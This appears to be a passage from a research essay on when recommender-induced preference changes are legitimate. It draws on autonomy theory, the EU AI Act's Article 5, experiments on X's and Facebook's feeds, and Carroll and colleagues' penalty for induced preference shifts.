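In the first example from Ammann's post, Daniel sleeps through part of a jazz concert he attends with a friend. The friend adores jazz, and Daniel suspects he has missed something valuable in it. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but the music gradually begins to sound different, and he comes to love it as his friend does.

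Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love jazz, and Elsa comes to love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

Most people would say that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. The love of jazz can't be what went wrong, since they share it. Ammann also thinks it is unclear how anyone could judge a change of values by its result, since the change alters the standard for judging. She therefore applies "legitimacy" to how the change came about, much as political philosophers apply the word to the procedures of institutions. She presented a short version of the argument to AI researchers in a 2023 workshop paper,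 *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

Her criterion is how far the person directs the change and how far they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel started the process himself and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose.

Ammann finds Finley's case unclear. Finley did not suspect that jazz was worth exploring and simply received the videos. The company designed its software mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect or stop. Still, nobody drugged Finley, and whatever effect the feed had was much milder than the cult's conditioning. Experiments are needed to find out how much a feed weakens someone's ability to stop.

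By the time Finley is buying concert tickets and reading books, Finley is behaving much as Daniel did. Daniel's inkling may have come from his friend, and an inkling could also come from a feed.

### Earlier tests of whether a desire is one's own

Philosophers have worked on similar tests under the name *autonomy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulative or distorting forces. In one influential account, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One rejects his craving, while the other approves of it and so identifies with it. If such approval makes a desire one's own, Elsa's love of jazz is her own, because she is delighted to have it.

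Gerald Dworkin, who had earlier described parents' restrictions as a wager on the child's later approval, thought identifying with a desire was not enough. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he required the process of identification to meet procedural constraints too, a condition he later called *procedural independence*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists what it excludes: internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. The list disqualifies Elsa's cult but doesn't help much with Finley, since anyone unsure about Finley is unsure whether the conditioning was acceptable. Carter had the same trouble defining "warped" preferences.

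According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin eventually dropped identification as an explicit requirement and replaced it with, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. This is closer to Ammann's criterion, which also concerns what a person can do rather than what she approves of.

John Christman offered a more definite test in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

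- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Daniel easily passes Christman's test. Finley probably passes too, since someone who learns that a company promoted the videos to sell advertising may not mind and may keep listening. Ammann's test can give a different result, because it depends on what people could have done about the process rather than what they think of it. Finley may have no complaint about the process but was in no position to stop it.

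In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admits two remaining problems. Irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have thought on reflection, which resembles Newey's complaint about Williams's imaginary histories. A person may also value a desire but object to how they acquired it, or the reverse. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates his crotchety old teacher's methods.

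A later version of the test handles the pianist's case by focusing on the trait itself. Quante (2012) quotes it in *Autonomous by default* from Christman's 2009 book. The person imagines reflecting on the trait at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of its history. The trait is her own if she would not then feel alienated from it, meaning that she feels constrained by it and decidedly wants to repudiate it. Quante objects that this excludes only extreme inner conflict. If someone is uneasy about her taste for strangers' quarrels but keeps opening the app, that taste would still pass the test.

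The later version is better for deciding whether the pianist's love of playing is his own, and the earlier one for deciding whether his teacher acted well, because the earlier one allows him to condemn the lessons without giving up the piano. Elsa could likewise leave the cult, denounce everything it did to her and still listen to Coltrane, so an evaluator would be wrong to count her love of jazz in the cult's favour.

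### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Ammann takes the idea of Daniel's inkling from Agnes Callard, a philosopher who studies how people acquire new values by their own efforts. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard distinguishes two ways of doing so. In *self-cultivation*, a person changes to serve something she already values. Callard gave up vegetarianism because she valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat. In *aspiration*, a person tries to acquire a value she can't yet fully appreciate. Callard's example is Bill, who has never liked classical music but takes a class, listens to a piece every night and subscribes to the symphony. He doesn't expect it to relax him or impress anyone. If he says he is doing it for the value of music, he sounds unconvincing, because he doesn't appreciate that value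 yet.

Self-cultivators have a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have, and they know why they have it. An aspirant like Bill or Daniel has at most the beginnings of one. Self-cultivators and aspirants both differ from people who merely undergo a change, like someone who notices after years abroad that she has lost her accent.

Aspirants often need help. Callard remembers a teacher who would stare at her while she spoke and often reply only "Another sentence", and to her surprise she would find one. The teacher influenced her a great deal, but Callard still did the work. A recommender could in principle help someone this way, though a feed that keeps Finley watching with as little effort as possible does nearly the opposite.

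However, aspiration cannot serve as a neutral test of legitimacy. Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and argues that her distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation only makes sense for such changes. A recruit might work just as hard to become a gangster, guided by just as vague an inkling, but on her view he isn't aspiring. To call Daniel an aspirant, an evaluator must first decide that jazz is worth loving, which is the judgement Ammann hoped to avoid. If the evaluator looks only at who did the work, the gangster passes the test too.

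### If the capacity to reflect has changed too

Suppose the cult also teaches Elsa that conditioning is the kindest way to open a closed mind. A visitor explains exactly how the cult produced her love of jazz, and she calmly replies that she is grateful. She does not reject the process, but the cult produced her opinion of it along with her taste in music.

A standard objection to theories that rely on reflection is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a manipulated person's judgements about her desires may be as tainted as the desires. If we need a second judgement to certify the first, we need a third to certify the second, and so on without end.

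Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives another reason to doubt such judgements. Someone who asks whether one of her values is worth having still holds that value, which biases her answer. She can set it aside by asking whether a person with only her other values ought to adopt it. But she isn't that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what she should value. The answer might still help an outside evaluator who wants a standpoint the cult hasn't shaped, provided the cult hasn't changed her other values.

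One reply is to require that Elsa be sober, rested and unafraid when she reflects, and that she know how the cult works. Christman's later version adds that she should reflect in a variety of conditions, perhaps after a month at her sister's house or after talking to former members. If her gratitude disappears in those conditions, it depended on the cult's presence. If it survives, the evaluator learns less, because a lasting change made by the cult would survive too. The cult will also say that staying with her sister distorts Elsa's reflection, so someone has to decide which conditions are distorting.

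Quante suggests treating people as autonomous by default and asking for a justification only when someone raises a specific challenge. This stops the regress, because nobody has to certify every level of approval. The approach suits ordinary life, where we don't make friends prove that they really like their hobbies, but it handles covert influence badly, because a person who hasn't noticed the influence has no reason to raise a challenge.

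A ban on deception stops the regress more cleanly, because an evaluator doesn't need anyone's approval to compare what the cult told its recruits with what it did. But honesty isn't enough to make an intervention legitimate. A drug would affect Elsa even if she had read a complete account of its chemistry, and Finley might understand exactly how the software ranks videos and still be unable to put the phone down.

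The remaining reply is the second half of Ammann's criterion, which requires a working exit at each step. An exit helps because people can use it early, while they still have most of their old preferences. Suppose someone undergoing a change can leave in any of ten weeks. If the change is good for her, she has a 2% chance of leaving each week. If it is bad, she has a 20% chance of leaving in the first week, and her chance in later weeks depends on whether the process wears down her ability to judge it.

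| | Chance of leaving in week 1 | Chance of leaving in week 10 | Chance she is still there after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good change | 2% | 2% | 82% |
| Bad change, judgement intact | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Bad change, chance of leaving halves each week | 20% | 0.04% | 65% |

If her judgement would have remained intact during a bad change, an evaluator who began with a probability of 0.5 that the change was good can raise it to 0.88 when he learns that she stayed. If her judgement would have faded, as in the last row, he can raise it only to 0.56. She is free to leave in both cases, so checking that users can delete their accounts is not enough. The evaluator also has to find out whether people who dislike what is happening actually leave.

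People who can always leave may still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. In a well-known puzzle, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. One pill seems worth taking for the good he could do with the money. But having taken it, he minds the second slightly less, and after fifty he hardly minds the next, so he keeps going even though he could stop at any point. He could protect himself by making a binding agreement at the start to take no more than one, but this is a Ulysses contract and carries the same risk of lock-in as the psychiatric kind.

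### Welcome changes that nobody can stop

Some good changes can't be backed out of once they have begun. A reader of Ammann's post compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable, even though it failed Ammann's test, if the person would endorse it both now and later, with fuller knowledge.

Ammann sees the appeal of this, but doubts that each person has a single better-informed self, or that anyone could find out what that self would accept. She admits that her criterion will sometimes forbid good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She would rather lose such benefits than abandon legitimacy, which she thinks risks much worse outcomes.

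The button is an easy case for her, since whoever presses it changes billions of people without asking them. It is harder to object to a depressed patient who asks for supervised treatment with psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. He can't stop the experience for several hours, and he may come out of it caring about different things. Having a child is even harder to undo. If the patient decided freely and knew he couldn't stop partway, it seems wrong to call the change illegitimate for that reason alone. But being unable to stop does affect how much we can infer from his later approval. He would have had to finish the treatment even if it had been going badly, so finishing it is no evidence in its favour.

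People also give up control deliberately. A woman who enters a convent promises to obey her superiors, and she expects a life of obedience to change what she wants. Dworkin accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at the command of others, even as a slave. Other philosophers require *substantive independence*. In their view, a person is not autonomous while others constrain how she forms her desires, even if she freely chose that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that this requirement restricts autonomy to ways of life that a particular theorist finds acceptable.

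*Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) discusses this as the paradox of the willing slave or, in its feminist version, the deferential housewife. Walsh suggests that deference is easier to reconcile with autonomy if we think of autonomy as extending over time and into the future. For the nun, this would favour a long probationary period before her final vows, with a real chance to go home.

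She also has a meta-preference, which is to become someone who wants what her order wants. Like a patient's self-binding directive, this preference came before the change, so the change can't have produced it, but it covers only what she understood. Elsa may have wanted to join a group of jazz lovers, but that was not consent to the drugs.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, puts a partial process test into law. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

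1. The system uses subliminal techniques that operate beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

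The first two conditions concern the process, but the third is counterfactual and the fourth concerns the outcome. The Act's preamble mentions sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. If Elsa's cult conditioned its members with a chatbot, it would not break this rule merely by making them love jazz. It might break it if the chatbot damaged their mental health or manipulated them into handing over their savings. The cult would fail Ammann's criterion either way. Because of the harm threshold, regulators don't have to investigate every artificial taste, but they do have to judge outcomes, which a pure process test avoids.

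The article also applies to decisions rather than to preferences as such. An app could slowly change what its users enjoy without breaking the rule, until the change led to a harmful decision. People could dispute whether the word "purposefully" covers systems like those Carroll and colleagues describe, which can learn to influence people without anyone planning it. But the distortion itself need not be intentional, and according to the preamble, an intention to cause significant harm may not be necessary either.

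The article does not make a user's approval a defence, so a system that meets all four conditions is unlawful even if she gives it five stars. Her opinion could still matter as evidence, for example if she says that she would have made the same decision anyway or that it did her no harm. A regulator would have to ask whether the system had also shaped those answers, and she cannot speak for other people it harmed. The preamble gives more weight to consent given beforehand. It protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness, and mentions patients' explicit consent as an example of the standards that treatment must meet.

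Ammann's criterion relies on the choices people make, or could make, while their preferences are changing. The intervention has barely affected those preferences in the first week but may have replaced them by the tenth, so a bad intervention can meet the criterion if it changes people slowly enough that they never want to leave. Article 5 does not depend on their approval, but it does not cover manipulation that does no significant harm.

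## Switching off X's feed algorithm and asking again

A company that runs a feed like Finley's could try the removal test by switching off the recommender for a few weeks and then asking users what they thought, much as the Dutch patient's doctors consulted him with the stimulator off. If users still approved, the company could claim that the feed hadn't produced their approval, but an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) gives a reason to doubt that claim.

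### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X let people choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. The second survey was completed by 4,965 people.

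Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't. Among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who didn't.

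| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on made people more engaged. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm also moved their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's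 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky result runs from 1.8 to 13 points. But when the researchers combined all the policy and current-events questions into one index, they found a small conservative shift of 0.12 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

Switching the algorithm off barely changed opinions. None of the three opinions in the table changed by more than about one point, and the combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. A shortage of participants can't explain this, since the switching-off comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison. Judging by the reported p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the index runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This excludes −0.12, the change that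 would have fully reversed the effect of switching on.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had expected some effect on political attitudes, but not such a one-directional one (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

### The accounts people kept following

To find out what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers paid some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each feed would show them. A language model then classified the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one point higher in the algorithmic feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological one. The largest drop was in posts from news organisations, which made up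 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one.

People who were new to the algorithm began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among people who let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Those who had switched also followed more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase.

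A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts its user follows. Someone who finds an activist through the algorithm and follows him will therefore keep seeing his posts after switching the algorithm off. The researchers checked what users newly exposed to the algorithm would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than it was for people who had never left that feed. Long-standing users of the algorithm did not change whom they followed when the researchers moved them off it.

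So switching off the algorithm doesn't restore the feed people had before it. If the woman with the video app had subscribed to several channels that show strangers quarrelling, a chronological feed would still show her their videos.

An evaluator could try to remove more of the algorithm's influence by restoring the list of accounts each person followed before using it. Users might reasonably object, since they chose to follow the accounts they added since. Restoring the list also might not restore their earlier opinions. Somebody who has spent a year reading that the investigations into Trump are a political attack may go on believing it without reminders. The experiment can't show whether such opinions would fade without the added accounts, because participants kept following them.

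### Approval that survives removal

If people keep their altered preferences after an intervention ends, asking again may be little better than asking the first time.

Suppose that 90% of people would approve of a good intervention. If the intervention were bad, 30% of people whose preferences it hadn't altered would approve of it, as would 85% of people whose preferences it had altered. An evaluator starts with a probability of 0.5 that the intervention was good. The evaluator switches it off and asks one person, who approves.

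| Share who keep their altered preferences after removal | Share who would approve of a bad intervention | Probability it was good, after one person approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.75 |
| Half | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| All | 85% | 0.51 |

The evaluator has to know which row applies, but can't determine this from the answers people give after the intervention is removed. If their approval collapses, it depended on having the intervention in place. If it holds steady, the intervention either never changed their preferences or had a lasting effect on them.

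Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) encountered this ambiguity in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they moved consenting users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they were not significantly less polarised than users who kept the algorithm. They also did not differ significantly in how much they knew about the news or in whether they voted.

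The Meta experiment only switched the algorithms off, so it doesn't show that they had little political influence. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no effect, but switching it on did. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Meta's users, like X's, may have kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

This explanation is possible but not established. Meta's algorithms may really have had little political effect, since they promoted different content to a different audience from X's. The researchers who ran the Meta experiment also suggested that three months might have been too short for a change in the feed to affect polarisation. Switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it would help settle the question, but such people are hard to find on a platform where the algorithm is the default. Researchers may have to use a model to estimate what users would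 have wanted without it.

### Other explanations for the results on X

Gauthier and colleagues never asked participants whether they approved of the feed or wanted to keep it. They measured political opinions, and people can hold opinions a feed has given them while thinking the feed is bad. If seven weeks of exposure can change someone's view of Zelensky, it could plausibly change their view of the feed too, but nobody has shown that it did. The increase in engagement doesn't show approval either, since people may use a feed more without thinking it good for them.

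The results also don't show that the new opinions are worse than the old ones. Some participants may have changed their minds because they came across good arguments about immigration. The feed's content gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithm showed people more posts from activists and far fewer from news organisations. Still, a move to the right is no more a sign of manipulation than a move to the left would be.

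The changes were also limited. Participants did not change their party allegiance or become more hostile to the other side. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect on opinions, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

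A more serious problem for the removal test's critics is that the researchers assigned people to feeds only during the experiment. People who started on the chronological feed had deliberately left the default. They were slightly older, more likely to have been to college, and more often used X for hard news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off persisted when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on these traits. But the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

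If people who accept the default feed are harder to influence, the algorithm might never have changed their opinions, so switching it off would have had nothing to reverse. The similarity of the three rows in the table would then be a coincidence, and long-standing users of the algorithm would have been more conservative from the start.

A direct test would move randomly chosen people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and later back, surveying them each time. Nobody in this experiment made both moves. Nature Asia overstates the evidence in its press summary when it says that the effects endure after algorithmic curation is removed, because the researchers inferred this by comparing different groups of people.

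The effects also may not last indefinitely. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably used it at some point, yet their opinions still shifted when they went back to it. The effects of their first exposure may have worn off, or they may have left before it changed their opinions much.

Even with these doubts, the experiment weakens the removal test. The newly exposed users followed more conservative accounts, and random assignment makes it likely that the algorithm was the cause. Those accounts would have appeared in their chronological feeds as soon as they switched back, so an evaluator who questioned them then would have been questioning people whom the algorithm still influenced.

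### Four weeks without Facebook

Leaving a platform removes the accounts a user follows as well as the algorithm. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised and they reported being somewhat happier.

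Gauthier and colleagues think deactivation may have political effects when switching off an algorithm doesn't because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. They also cite *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024), a later deactivation experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's net share of self-reported votes, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

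The 2018 experiment came closer than the X experiment to asking people whether they approve of the platform, because it measured how much they valued access before and after a month away. The procedure and the figures below come from an early version of the paper (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), and some of the figures differ slightly in the journal version.

1. On 11 October, each participant named the smallest payment she would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer. If it was higher than her figure, she would deactivate her account and receive the offer, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The median figure was $100.
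2. The computer had offered some participants $102 and most of the others nothing. Among people willing to accept less than $102, this divided those who left Facebook from those who stayed at random.
3. Once they knew which group they were in, participants named a price for staying off Facebook for a further four weeks, beginning on 8 November.
4. On 8 November, they named a price for those same four weeks again.

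Both groups had therefore priced the same period twice, but one had spent the time in between without Facebook. The price rose slightly among people who had stayed on, perhaps because Thanksgiving was approaching and they wanted to keep in touch, and fell slightly among those who had been away. Compared with the change among people who had stayed on, the price among those who had been away dropped by about $14, or 13% of the $103 they had asked for in October.

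Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had been away also reported using the Facebook app for 12 fewer minutes a day than the others, who averaged 53. The reduction was less than half that size, and not statistically significant, among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings instead of estimating it. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% of those who had been away still had deactivated accounts, compared with 2% of the others.

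### Which price should count

Allcott and colleagues treat the price people named after a month away as the more accurate one. In their model, what Facebook is worth to someone in a given month depends on three things:

value = basic value + habit, if she used it the month before + anything special about that month

When a current user predicts this value for a future month, she adds an error, which the researchers call α. A month without Facebook removes the error. The seasonal change affects both groups equally, so it drops out when they are compared:

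change in price among people who left − change in price among people who stayed = −α

On this model, α was about $14. The equation measures how much more the price fell among people who left, but the claim that their first price was the mistaken one rests on the assumption that people know better after a month away. Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear which valuations should count for welfare, and they report the prices from all three occasions for readers who would choose differently.

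There is a good case for their choice, because participants had to imagine a month without Facebook in October and had lived through one by November. One of them had wrongly predicted that she would miss seeing what everyone was doing each day. Afterwards she said, "I really didn't miss it at all."

The measurements of well-being support the same conclusion. An index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations among people who left. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found smaller improvements in two large experiments before the 2020 election, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These are self-reports from people who knew whether they had deactivated, but saying you feel less anxious is at least different from saying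 you want less Facebook.

However, taking Facebook away is also an intervention. In a month, people may lose the habit of checking it, drift out of groups they used to enjoy and fill the time with something else. Somebody who no longer knows what her friends are planning may ask for less money to stay away because she has forgotten what she is missing, or has persuaded herself that it wasn't worth having. Most of the people who left said that deactivation had been good for them, but they said so after the intervention, so their approval needs the same scrutiny as later approval of the feed.

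Participants' answers about Facebook suggest that at least some of them had learned something. Those who had been away were more likely than the others to say that Facebook helps people follow the news and that people would miss it if they used it less. They also wrote more about both its good and bad effects on their lives. If the month had simply turned them against Facebook, their answers would probably all have become more hostile.

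The later price deserves more weight to the extent that it fell because people discovered something, such as that they slept better or didn't miss the arguments, but no special weight if it fell only because a habit had weakened. Researchers could separate the two by letting people return to Facebook for a month and then asking for a third price. If the price climbed back to its October level even though people still remembered their month away, that would suggest that each answer mostly reflected how they had spent the previous few weeks. If it stayed low, they had probably learned something that lasted. The reduction in use several weeks later is some evidence of learning, but it is weak because the iPhone figures are doubtful.

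Either way, most of the price remained after the month away, perhaps partly because everyone else was still on Facebook. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. The platforms made students better off by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off when the measure also counted the harm that a popular platform does to people who don't use it. Large shares of active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist.

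A student like this may demand $100 to quit Instagram alone and still wish that nobody had it. A month away wouldn't reveal that wish, because her friends would keep posting without her. Like the heroin user in withdrawal, she may want Instagram back partly because it has made life without it worse.

The removal test relies on users' preferences after the intervention has stopped, but the intervention may already have changed those preferences and the list of accounts users follow, which helps sustain them. A bad feed could pass the test if its effects last longer than the researchers wait, or if leaving is miserable because everyone else still uses it.

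## Estimating what users of a recommender would otherwise have wanted

A company could try to estimate what its users would have wanted without its recommender, and so apply the counterfactual test without switching the recommender off. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to make this estimate from records that platforms already keep.

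### From clicks to predicted preferences

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a model on logs of what the recommender showed each user and what she chose. The model learns to estimate her preferences and how they move as she uses the feed.
2. They simulate a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The recommender offers some items, the model predicts what the user will choose and how her preferences will change, and the cycle repeats.
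3. They compare the predicted preferences with the ones she would have developed in conditions they consider safe.
4. They train the new recommender with a penalty for the difference.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the first step needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that a user's chance of choosing an item is proportional to:

the item's share of the feed × e^(β × the item's value to her)

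Here β measures how consistently she chooses what she values. Suppose the woman with the video app picks quarrels 80% of the time. If quarrels fill 80% of her feed, then under the model she likes them no more than anything else. If they fill only half of it, the model implies that she prefers them, because the exponential term must be four times as large for quarrels as for the alternatives. If the assumption about choices is wrong, the inferred preferences will be wrong too.

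The researchers use two standards for a safe change. One is the user's initial preferences, but a recommender judged only by those would tend towards lock-in. The other is what they call *natural preference shifts*, which would ideally be the changes in a user's preferences if she could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. There is no data on such a person, so they substitute the changes that would occur if the recommender showed her random content.

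The penalty compares what the items she chooses are worth to her with what they would have been worth to someone with the safe preferences, rather than directly measuring how far her preferences have moved. In practice, this means scoring each item from three standpoints and adding the scores, which have equal weight in the experiments.

| Standpoint | Quarrel clip | Long interview |
|---|---|---|
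| Her preferences under the new recommender | 9 | 4 |
| Her initial preferences | 2 | 8 |
| Her preferences if she had seen random content | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 19 |

A recommender that optimises only for engagement would show her the clip, while the penalised one would show her the interview. But her altered preferences still count for a third of the penalised recommender's total, so it would show her the clip if it could make her value the clip at 15.

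### What the penalty did to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. They based these users on a theory of chosen preferences by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people tend to adopt preferences that will make them happier with what they expect to get, rather like Elster's fox. The simulated users also expect future feeds to contain even more of whatever is most common in the present one. If a feed contains 60% quarrels and 40% interviews, they expect the next to contain about 77% quarrels, so they would be happier with it if they liked quarrels.

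Users' preferences were points on a circle and started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and much more predictable around 270°, so a recommender had more to gain by moving users to 270°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove most users there. One that considered only the next choice pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Users shown random content drifted towards 80°.

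| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept users of the long-term recommender much closer to the safe preferences. It also reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company might disagree. The rise in the total from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise that total.

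These results rely on the rules that actually governed the simulated users, but a company would have only a model learned from logs. The learned model predicted users' next preferences about as well as a calculation that used the true rules, even when its assumption about users' choices was somewhat wrong. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the model's predictions scored 15.52 when tested with the true rules, so the model's errors did little harm to training.

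They did more harm to evaluation. Measured by natural preferences, the unpenalised long-term recommender was worth −1.09, but the learned model's estimate was 2.05. The penalised version was worth 4.57, and the estimate was 3.88. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but shrank the gap between them by about two-thirds. A company relying on these estimates would have been much less alarmed by the manipulative recommender than it should have been.

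The logs were also unusually helpful. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender showed an even mix of all content, almost the same as the random baseline, 80% of the time. In the other half, it chose at random among feeds dominated by one kind of content. Real logs come mostly from recommenders that chose content to hold people's attention, so they contain much less evidence of how people behave when shown a random feed.

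### Real users and random feeds

Later work with real data has tested only parts of this method. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) used records of people's book choices and found that the profiles its model learned changed along with the categories they chose. This shows that a model can follow changes that happened, but not that it can work out what people would otherwise have wanted. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) compared a model's predictions with the results of a Netflix experiment that boosted particular titles. The comparison measured how much more often those titles appeared, so it tested predictions about recommendations rather than preferences.

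*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) comes closest to trying the random baseline on real people. From February 2023 until the end of the year, an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with random posts, without telling them. About 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Kalra analysed data from 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

In the first month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic (rude or abusive) posts. But they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content sought out posts that the feed wasn't showing them, and reported spending more time on other apps. A survey after the experiment showed no detectable difference between the two groups' political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a difference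 of about five percentage points.

Kalra concludes that people's online behaviour comes mainly from tastes they already have. If so, simulated users who readily adopt convenient preferences are a poor model of real ones, and there is less preference change for the penalty to prevent. However, everyone in the experiment had already used the personalised feed, so random posts, like switching off X's algorithm, may have failed to undo the earlier effects of personalisation. Giving newcomers a random feed from their first day would be more informative, but Kalra's sample left out anyone who joined after the experiment began.

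### Random content as a baseline

A random feed is also different from having no recommender. Without a recommender, the woman with the video app might search for cooking lessons, ask friends what to watch or go for a walk. A random feed shows her whatever people have uploaded, which may have been made to please earlier algorithms. If 70% of the videos are quarrels, about 70% of her supposedly natural feed will be quarrels too. On Kalra's platform, the random feed was centred on what an average user of the algorithm would see.

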